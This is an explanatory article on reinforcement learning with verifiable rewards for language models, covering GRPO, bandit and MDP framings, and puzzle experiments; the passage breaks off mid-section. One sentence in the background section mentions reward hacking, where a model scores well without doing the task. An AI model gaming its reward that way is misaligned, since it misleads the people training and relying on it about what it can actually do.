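# Why math and code benchmarks for training language models by reinforcement learning test little sequential decision-making

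## Background: training on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. It is one of several finishing stages that come after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Most of the problems are in mathematics, where the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or in code, where it runs tests. Critics grant that this improves reasoning, but they object that the problems leave out much of what makes acting in the world hard: long runs of decisions that depend on one another, facts the agent cannot see, and outcomes that depend partly on chance.

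### Sample, check, update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models. The established method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function that returns a fixed reward (10 in this paper) for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set contained about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition math problems and instructions with constraints that a program can verify.

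In each round of training, the trainer samples several complete answers to a problem from the model. The answers differ because the model picks each token with some randomness. A program checks every answer, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

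*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. At each of 10,400 training steps, the paper's first model, R1-Zero, produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned, apart from a bonus for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

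DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. An exact check on the answer is harder to exploit, which is a large part of the appeal of mathematics and code.

### How large a push each answer gets

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

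A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, while the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. The result, A_i, is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. (The full objective also limits how far a single step can move the model, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy.)

Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The average squared deviation is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Software that divides by three instead of four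 when it averages the squares gets 1.5 and −0.5, which is why *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention for the standard deviation among the things that affect the estimate.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If the correct answer began with a false start and then recovered, the false start receives the same 1.73 as the step that fixed it. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and one mistake, every token in it receives −0.58, including those in the sound steps.

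If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, none scores above or below the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update scales with the group's standard deviation, which equals √(k(G − k)) / G when k of G answers are correct. That gives 0.43 for one correct answer in four, 0.5 for two, and 0 for none or all. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. A problem is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. The same would hold for an interactive task scored as a success or a failure.

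### One drive to the station, three ways

The criticism uses terms from the theory of sequential decisions, which distinguishes tasks by how many choices the agent makes and how much it can see. A drive to catch a train can illustrate all of these terms.

In the simplest version, the driver reads the morning traffic bulletin, picks one of three routes, sticks to it, and finds out on arrival how long it took. This is a *contextual bandit*. A context x (the bulletin) is drawn from some distribution, the agent chooses one action y (the route), and it receives a reward r(x, y). The episode then ends, and tomorrow's bulletin does not depend on today's route. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(y | x), and the aim is to maximize expected reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods for training language models on human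 preferences treat the task this way, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action.

Now let the driver choose again at every junction, with a screen that shows the car's position, the time, and the traffic on every street. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states S, here every possible combination of position, time and traffic;
- a set of actions A, such as left, right or straight on;
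- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The agent tries to maximise the expected total of its rewards, with the reward at step t weighted by γ^t. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so a driver who can read the screen doesn't need to remember the journey so far. Unlike in a bandit, an action affects the situations that follow. A driver who takes the bridge can no longer take the tunnel, and a turn that saves a minute now may add ten later. An MDP's transitions can be deterministic, as in an empty town where each turn always leads to the same next situation, or stochastic, as when an accident might close a lane.

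In the last version, the screen is broken. The driver can see only the road ahead, but the jam beyond the next bend will still decide whether the driver makes the train. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines a POMDP by adding to an MDP a set of possible observations and a rule giving the probability of each observation in each situation. Because the current view no longer shows the whole situation, the driver has to act on the history, meaning everything seen and done so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes the policy for language-model agents this way, as a choice conditioned on all past observations and actions. Remembering earlier observations can now help the driver, and so can taking a detour just to see whether the bridge is clear.

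A contextual bandit is an MDP that stops after one action, and an MDP is a POMDP in which the observation reveals the whole state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conventional reinforcement learning on language models from what it calls agentic reinforcement learning. It describes the conventional kind as a "degenerate" MDP with a horizon of one, where any response always ends the episode, and the agentic kind as a POMDP with many steps.

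### The usual problems

Five collections come up again and again in this debate.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, the task is to work out how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a single boxed answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, in which the model writes 164 short Python functions. Each is checked with unit tests, small programs that compare the function's output with the expected one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and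 colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, and the model must change the code so that the project's own tests pass. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators that produce fresh puzzles at adjustable difficulty, each with a program to check the answers.

The five datasets often called "RLVR benchmarks" differ in whether they provide training problems, test problems or both. GSM8K and MATH each reserve about 7,500 problems for training, and *Tulu 3* trained on both sets. HumanEval has no training set. The SWE-bench issues are for testing, and Jimenez and colleagues collected a separate 19,000 examples from 37 other projects for training. Reasoning Gym can supply problems for either purpose.

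### The criticism

*Agentick* (Berseth, May 2026) presents a new benchmark of small grid-world tasks for decision-making agents and briefly criticizes these problems. In a related-work paragraph on RLVR training environments, Berseth names all five collections and says they have "limited sequential complexity". Berseth writes that "episodes are single-turn or short-horizon", that transitions are fully deterministic, and that the environments have no partial observability or interaction among several agents. Berseth contrasts them with tasks that run for many steps and require exploration and credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a later reward.

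The same paragraph calls the existing environments "valuable for eliciting reasoning capabilities", so its criticism is about what they leave out. The paragraph also helps justify a competing product, and it asserts that the properties are missing without measuring them. The claims are still worth checking, and anyone can check most of the properties by looking at how a task works. Each benchmark needs a separate check because a GSM8K problem and a SWE-bench issue have little in common beyond automatic grading at the end.

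Some items on the list overlap. "Fully deterministic transitions" and "no stochastic dynamics" are the same criticism. The absence of other agents is a separate one, and the general theory of settings with several agents is the Markov game, where each agent has its own actions and rewards. But for a single learner, other agents that follow fixed rules are part of the environment, like the other cars on the way to the station. They make the environment harder to predict and, if their intentions are hidden, harder to observe. The list therefore reduces to horizon, observability and chance, plus the difficulty of assigning credit, which results from a long horizon.

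These gaps come from the kind of problem people have chosen to check, not from checkability itself. A program can verify that a driver reached the station by nine o'clock as easily as it can verify a sum, and Agentick's rewards are verifiable in this sense.

### Measuring, teaching and ability

Berseth ends the paragraph by saying that long, uncertain tasks pose challenges that current RLVR benchmarks "do not expose". This could mean that the benchmarks don't reveal models' weaknesses at such tasks, or that they don't give models practice at them. The paper offers Agentick as both a test and a training ground. Both claims are separate from a third, about what today's models can do.

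The first is about **measuring**. A score on these problems is weak evidence of whether a model can act well over many dependent decisions under uncertainty. One can largely settle this by inspecting the tasks. If no problem in a test hides anything that a model could uncover by acting, the test cannot measure how well a model does this.

The second claim, about **teaching**, is that practice on these problems does not improve that kind of acting. This does not follow from the first claim, because training on one thing often improves another. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on algorithmic puzzles alone, and its accuracy on algebra rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. Transfer can also be negligible. When they trained the same model on generated mathematics problems, its score on MATH rose by 9.7 points, but a different model of about the same size gained only 1.1,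 and neither gained more than half a point on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, while its average over all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. These results all concern transfer between sets of written problems, mostly of a similar kind. Finding out whether practice on written problems helps in an interactive task requires testing the same model on that task before and after the training.

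The third claim, about **ability**, is that current language models are poor at long, uncertain tasks. This doesn't follow from the other two claims, because RLVR on mathematics and code is one stage of training among several. A model may have learned the relevant skill from its original training text, from human demonstrations, or from interactive training that its developer never described. The only way to find out is to test the model on such a task. Even then, a good or poor result would not show that the mathematics problems had caused it.

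## Tokens as actions: when a long answer is a single decision

Berseth describes the mathematics benchmarks as single-turn or short-horizon, though a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it commits to an answer, choosing each one based on those before it. A competition problem takes more decisions than most board games if every token counts as a decision, but only one if just the finished answer counts. Researchers use both descriptions, and the two are mathematically compatible. This does not establish the stronger conclusion, which some have drawn from the second description, that reinforcement learning on such problems is hardly reinforcement learning at all.

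### The token-level MDP

The first description is the *token-level MDP*. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, match the parts of an MDP to text generation. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of tokens y_1 to y_T:

- the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far, (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1});
- the action a_t is the next token, y_t;
- the transition appends that token to the text, with probability 1;
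- the reward is the checker's score for the complete answer;
- the discount factor γ is 1, because every episode ends and a late token matters as much as an early one.

The token-level MDP is unusual because its transition rule is fully known, since it only appends the chosen token to the state. After the prompt, nothing from outside the model enters the state. Each state also contains every token that led to it, so two different sequences never reach the same state, and the state space is a tree that branches at every token. A driver, by contrast, can reach the same junction by two different roads, and with a working screen it doesn't matter which one they took.

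The second description treats the whole answer as the action. *From r to Q* (2024) uses both descriptions, with one set of symbols for tokens and another for complete responses. Training software also mixes them. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Proximal Policy Optimization usually works token by token, while GRPO scores the answer as a whole. Many GRPO implementations also penalize each token that drifts from the reference model.

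### From many tokens to one choice

Getting from the first description to the second takes three steps. Start with the probability of an answer. The model picks one token at a time and the transitions add no chance of their own, so the probabilities multiply:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The product is a probability distribution over complete answers. Next, take the total reward of an episode. Only the finished text earns anything, so the total is r(x, y). Finally, average over prompts and answers:

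J = E_x E_{y ~ π(· | x)} [ r(x, y) ]

This is the objective of a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as a single action. The model builds that action token by token, as a driver might write down a route street by street before leaving the house.

A long answer can be treated as a single decision even if some rewards come before the end. If the checker also rewarded intermediate steps, the total reward would still depend only on the prompt and the finished text. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) assigns more value to solutions that come early within a token limit, and that value also depends only on the prompt and the text. Treating the answer as one decision does require that nothing unpredictable arrives between the first token and the last. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language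 Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) say that training with verifiable rewards corresponds to a contextual bandit. They confine their analysis to that setting because in a conversation the next state depends on the human's reply.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible actions, but in practice the choice is much narrower. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) groups the answers to a given problem into a small number of "reasoning modes", such as standard solution paths, and treats each mode as one option of the bandit.

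The bandit view had practical consequences before the term RLVR existed. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that modelling partial answers is unnecessary when only complete answers receive rewards. They were training on human preferences, with a reward model supplying the score. In Proximal Policy Optimization, a setting called λ controls how far the algorithm relies on learned estimates for partial answers. Reward was highest with λ at 1, where the update uses the actual outcome, and fell steadily as λ decreased. The simplest policy-gradient methods beat Proximal Policy Optimization by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there was little of the noise that learned estimates are meant to reduce.

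In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simplified the procedure further by training small models on one problem, with one sampled answer per round and the raw 0 or 1 as the training signal. After around 200 rounds, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters went from solving its GSM8K training problem about 10% of the time to every time. Its score on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to about 40%. A starting score of 2% is suspiciously low for an instruction-tuned model, so part of the gain may come from learning to format its answers as expected. An OLMo model of similar size learned its training problem without improving on the test set.

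### *RL in Name Only?*

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, draw the most far-reaching conclusion from the bandit reduction. They argue that GRPO, as people apply it to language models, amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given texts by raising the probability of each token in them. Their case rests on two structural assumptions in the usual formulation:

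1. **States are sequences of actions.** The state is the text so far, so it contains nothing except the prompt and the agent's own past choices.
2. **Credit is uniform.** The reward depends only on the final answer, and the algorithm spreads the resulting advantage evenly over all the tokens.

With these in place, they simplify the GRPO objective. For each token, GRPO computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the sample. It multiplies ρ by the advantage, clips the ratio so that one step cannot move the model too far, averages over the answer's tokens, and subtracts the penalty for drift. Samineni and colleagues first drop the penalty, citing work in which it made little difference. They then assume that the ratios stay within the clipping range. Because the advantage A_i is the same for every token in answer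 i, it moves outside the sum:

J = E [ (1/G) Σ_i (A_i / |o_i|) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} ]

G is the number of answers in the group, and |o_i| is the length of answer i in tokens. The correct answers to a prompt all have the same positive advantage, and the wrong ones all have the same negative advantage, so the sum splits into one part for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The gradient of ρ is ρ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The update therefore raises the log-probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

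Filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning does something very similar. The model samples answers, a checker filters them, the trainer fine-tunes the model on those that pass, and the cycle repeats. The similarity was already known. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes fine-tuning on filtered samples as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) derives this kind of fine-tuning as an approximation to a policy gradient, assuming that a wrong solution differs from a right one at only a few steps.

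The version of filtered supervised training that Samineni and colleagues compare most closely with GRPO keeps the wrong answers and lowers their probability. This stretches the word "supervised", since supervised training doesn't ordinarily push a model away from its examples. This version also samples from the current model, corrects for the age of the samples, clips the updates, and discards groups that are all right or all wrong, as GRPO does in effect. It differs from GRPO mainly in how it weights answers. When one answer in four is correct, GRPO gives the correct answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, while the filtered version gives them 0.5 and −0.5.

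### How close the match is

Samineni and colleagues trained six models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K or on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They also tested the GSM8K-trained Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered, correct answers only | Filtered, correct and wrong answers |
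|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 34.00 | 48.60 | 49.40 |
| DeepSeek-math-7B | GSM8K | 82.4 | – | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | – | 91.5 |

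On GSM8K, GRPO and the two-sided filter score close to each other at every model size, but the gaps are larger elsewhere. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 with the larger Llama model, it trails by 15 points and falls below the 40.8% the model scored before training. The tables give one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of either gap is due to chance.

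GSM8K is also a lenient test of whether two methods are equivalent. Samineni and colleagues tried a version that trained only on wrong answers, lowering their probability. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 76.04% on GSM8K, almost the same as the full method, but 0% on Countdown. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training. A model built for mathematics can do grade-school arithmetic, so the checker was presumably rejecting its answers because of their format. When much of the gain comes from learning to write answers in a format the checker accepts, quite different methods will reach similar scores.

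Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the more ordinary kind of filtering, which samples once from the untrained model and keeps only the correct answers. The test used a 4-billion-parameter model and a synthetic counting puzzle. On the main set of prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% against 66.9% for the filtered method, and on two other sets it led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. The filtered method was tuned over 27 training configurations, while GRPO used a recipe from earlier work. Even so, one round of filtering did not clearly improve on the untrained model's 67.3%. Three rounds, each with fresh samples from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the main set.

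Fresh sampling therefore accounts for some of GRPO's advantage. Chaudhry's iterated method sampled afresh three times instead of 300 and did not learn from wrong answers, so the rest of the advantage could come from either difference or both. This does not contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose closest match to GRPO also uses fresh samples and wrong answers. But the claim that "GRPO is just filtered fine-tuning" holds only when the filtered fine-tuning includes most of GRPO's components.

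### Why answers get longer

During R1-Zero's training the average answer grew much longer, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the training objective, which divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. Among correct answers with the same advantage, shorter ones are reinforced more per token.

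In their Countdown runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, both under GRPO and under the two-sided filter. Correct answers lengthened only slightly. When training used only correct answers, lengths stayed about level. These results fit the argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on selection. As training goes on, the model still gets the hard puzzles wrong, and it may write more on hard puzzles anyway.

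The dilution comes from dividing by length, a detail of one loss function that uniform credit does not require. Chaudhry's GRPO runs averaged the loss over tokens, so a token in a long wrong answer did not get a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer. The models still wrote longer answers than models trained by filtering. Up to 10.3% of their answers to test problems hit the length limit, compared with at most 3.3% for the filtered models. Dividing by length therefore can't fully explain the longer answers, at least on that task. Longer working may have been useful, since most of GRPO's improvement there was on the hardest problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58% with training on problems of mixed difficulty.

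### Sokoban is a bandit too

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. It takes planning because the keeper can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A careless second move can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices.

Sokoban is also deterministic, and the player sees the whole board at the start. A ten-move plan is a sequence of ten directions, and there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, such sequences, each of which either solves the puzzle or doesn't. A player who knows the rules can write out all ten moves in advance and do just as well as by choosing them one at a time. Sokoban is therefore a contextual bandit in the same sense as a mathematics problem. The starting board is the context, the sequence of moves is the action, and the reward is 1 or 0.

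The same rewriting works for any deterministic task with a known start. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this wider class the deterministic contextual MDP, in which the starting state varies at random and everything after it follows fixed rules. The agent may not know these rules at first, in which case it can learn about them by acting. The token-level MDP is a special case. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit view for language models is that the learner doesn't have to explore the dynamics, since they are deterministic.

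A problem that reduces to a contextual bandit can still require planning. Constructing the bandit's action may be the whole difficulty, although Samineni and colleagues write that generating tokens one by one serves "merely" to construct it. The player has to work out, without trying them, which of a million sequences will succeed, and the bandit formulation doesn't capture how hard that is. The reduction does establish that the agent needs no feedback along the way, but only if chance plays no part. On a day when accidents close lanes, a driver who follows a route written out at breakfast will do worse than one who can respond to the closures.

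### Where the likeness to fine-tuning comes from

The two structural assumptions do not contribute equally to the result. Shen and colleagues go through the standard derivation of the policy gradient for a general MDP, with transitions that may be random. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state times, for each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

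log p(τ) = log ρ(s_1) + Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here τ is the episode and ρ(s_1) is the probability of its starting state. Training changes the model's parameters. Neither the starting state nor the environment's rules depend on those parameters, so the first and last terms have a gradient of zero. What remains is

∇J = E [ R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where R(τ) is the total reward. The sum is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would follow if someone handed the model this episode as an example to copy. A policy gradient is therefore weighted fine-tuning on the agent's own episodes in every MDP, whether or not the transitions are deterministic.

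Suppose an agent plays a group of backgammon games from the same position, with dice affecting how each game unfolds. It scores each game against the group's average and gives every move in a game the same advantage. Each step of the simplification that Samineni and colleagues apply to GRPO still works, and the result is filtered fine-tuning on won and lost games. This doesn't turn backgammon into a bandit problem. The likeness to filtered fine-tuning comes from the second assumption, uniform credit. It doesn't depend on the first assumption, about states, which makes the bandit reduction possible.

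By design, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, which hides differences between steps that exist even when the model's own sampling is the only source of randomness. The *value* V(s) of a partial answer s is the probability that the model, continuing from there, will finish correctly. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, so V starts at 0.25. In one attempt, it sets up the right equation, and V rises to 0.6. It then drops a minus sign, and V falls to 0.1. It corrects the error, which raises V to 0.8, and finishes with the right answer, where V is 1.

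Shen and colleagues define the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. In the token-level MDP, an action leads to exactly one next state and no reward comes before the end, so the advantage of a step is the change in the state's value, V. The advantages of the four steps are +0.35, −0.5, +0.7 and +0.2. They add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.25. In the earlier example with one correct answer in four, the correct answer's reward also exceeded the group's mean by 0.75, before GRPO divided the difference by the standard deviation. GRPO estimates the total correctly but assigns it to every token, including those where the model lost the minus sign.

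Uniform credit is noisy, but leaving aside the divisions by length and standard deviation, it gives the same expected gradient as exact credit. Over many samples, dropped signs appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so training lowers their probability. The number of samples needed depends on how many other steps receive the same credit, and assigning separate credit to each token or turn is meant to reduce it.

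On GSM8K, learned estimates for partial answers brought no benefit. Samineni and colleagues also ran Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses such estimates, and it scored 81.9% against GRPO's 82.4% on DeepSeek's model and 91.8% against 92.1% on Qwen3-8B. Outside language models, however, evidence from standard reinforcement learning suggests that comparing whole episodes within a group generally cannot replace these estimates, according to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026).

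### Search inside the answer

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects to the bandit formulation because it maps prompts to complete sentences, while a language model produces text one token at a time. This makes no difference to the objective, since the product of the token probabilities is also a map from prompts to complete sentences. It matters more for what the model does while writing a long answer, when it can try an approach, reach a contradiction, go back and try another. On this view, reasoning is a search within the answer. Each new line changes what the model can work out next, and some lines are real decisions about where to look.

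Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026). Yuan and Xie wanted models to solve puzzles one move at a time, but they had to switch off written reasoning because a model that could reason first searched as if it contained its own simulator of the puzzle. In their example, they give Qwen3-4B a Sudoku grid and ask only for the next move. The model checks rows, columns and boxes and finds four cells it could fill, and its reasoning then turns to which one the user wants.

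A model that does this is looking ahead, and training on mathematics rewards it for doing so well. But it gets no new information while it reasons, because every line depends only on the prompt, what the model already knew, and the randomness of its own sampling. Similarly, a driver who studies a map all night will choose a better route but still won't know whether there is a jam on the bridge. Acting well over many steps involves both looking ahead and responding to new information, and a long written answer exercises only the first. The same problem can therefore look long when measured in tokens and short when measured in turns, and horizon has to be measured in turns when it refers to interaction with an environment.

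### Giving the model the board

Yuan and Xie also propose a remedy for the first structural assumption, that the state in the token-level MDP is the entire history. They suggest restoring explicit *Markov states*, which contain enough information about the current situation that the policy doesn't need the history. After each action, an environment, a set of rules or a second model computes the new state, and the policy receives it instead of the record of past actions.

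A small demonstration uses a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the lock forward, and the wrong one resets it. Two small neural networks trained on the lock differed only in their input. The network that saw the current position had learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. The one that saw the list of its past actions had not opened the lock after 800,000. The first network has ten positions to learn about, while the second has a number of possible histories that doubles with every action.

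The main experiment used Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki (a number grid with "greater than" signs between some cells) from Reasoning Gym. Language models were first fine-tuned briefly on example solutions and then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version of each model received the starting board and the moves so far, a second received only the current board, and a third received every board and every move. At test time, a separate model trained to predict the next board replaced the real environment. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over 128 attempts per puzzle.

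| Model | What it sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

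On harder Sokoban boards, which need 12 to 14 moves instead of 6 to 10, the versions given only the current board solved 31.6% and 66.9%, while those given the starting board and the moves solved none.

All three versions use the same puzzles, rules and reward. Showing the current board adds no information, because the starting board and the moves determine it. Each version is still a choice among action sequences, and so a contextual bandit. Yet changing the presentation takes Qwen3-4B from 2.3% to 76.1% on Sokoban. Formally equivalent tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn, which is a good reason not to infer much about training from the bandit reduction alone.

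Yuan and Xie also derive bounds on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. With action histories as the state, the bound depends on how well training covers the histories that the best policy would produce, and in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of moves. With Markov states, the bound depends on how well training covers situations, and there may be far fewer of these than histories. However, this bound includes an extra error of up to 2H³ε, where H is the number of moves and ε is the chance that the predicted next state is wrong. If ε is one in a thousand, the extra error can reach 2 for ten moves, where the highest possible total reward is 10. For 30 moves it can reach 54, which exceeds the highest possible reward of 30, so the bound guarantees nothing. All the proofs assume deterministic transitions.

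Another of their experiments tested the effect of uniform credit by replacing GRPO's single score with the exact advantage of each move, which a rule-based solver can calculate for these puzzles. Qwen3-4B, seeing only the starting board and its moves, then solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles, compared with 0.1% under ordinary GRPO. It did so without the preliminary fine-tuning. The version that saw the current board reached 64.8%. On Futoshiki, then, uniform credit caused much of the failure that had seemed to come from not seeing the current board.

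Yuan and Xie's experiments required models to name each move without any written reasoning, so the version without the board had to reconstruct it internally while computing a single short reply. They did not compare against a reasoning model, which can write out the board and update it as it goes. The comparison is therefore narrower than their claim of breaking a "capability ceiling" in how language models learn from reinforcement. Their proposal also needs a state that someone can define, such as the board in a puzzle. For mathematics, they suggest the set of results established so far, and for debugging, the current code together with its latest logs, but they tested neither.

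## Horizon: long outputs, many turns and binding commitments

A task can be long because the model writes a lot, because it exchanges many messages with an environment, or because its early decisions limit what it can do later. Berseth calls the usual benchmarks "short-horizon", meaning that they involve few exchanges. Exchanges are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much one decision constrains the next, which matters more to the criticism.

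### Tokens, turns and commitments

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average per AIME 2025 problem, compared with about 500 per GSM8K-level problem. An AIME answer is a single number, so nearly all of those tokens are working that the checker ignores, and the episode has one turn regardless of how long the working is.

Zhang estimates that agents that browse the web or repair software take from 10 to more than 100 turns, but many tests of such agents are shorter. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 163 benchmarks for sequential decisions and found a median of around 10 steps. Web and software tasks usually took fewer than 50 steps, and only four benchmarks reached 100,000. In mid-2025, then, many of the alternatives to math and code benchmarks also had short horizons.

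The number of turns a task takes also depends on the agent. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an agent hasn't solved a long problem if it needs 50 actions for a simple task because it keeps failing at one step. They define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal policy would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8, however many actions a particular agent takes.

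Even the intrinsic horizon does not measure how much the decisions depend on one another. A quiz of 100 unrelated questions has a horizon of 100, but a wrong answer to one question leaves the other 99 as hard as before. In an allocation task from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, an agent chooses among eight items in each of seven periods and pays for them all from one budget of 29 units. Before training on tasks of this kind, a Qwen model looked for the best combination in each period separately. It spent 27 units in the first three periods and scored 0, no better than a fixed default policy. After training, it planned all seven periods together and scored 1, the best possible result. This is a single pair of episodes, picked as an illustration, but both versions of the model had inspected all eight items and used the same code tool, so the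 untrained version did not fail for lack of information.

### Reversible and binding actions

If the same model had been drafting a written answer, it could have noticed the overspending in period four and started again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains the difference by separating an agent's context, meaning everything it has read and written, from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting the latest entries, but it can reverse the effects of only some actions on the world. Looking up a price changes nothing, and renaming a file can be undone by renaming it again. Other actions are impossible or impractical to undo.

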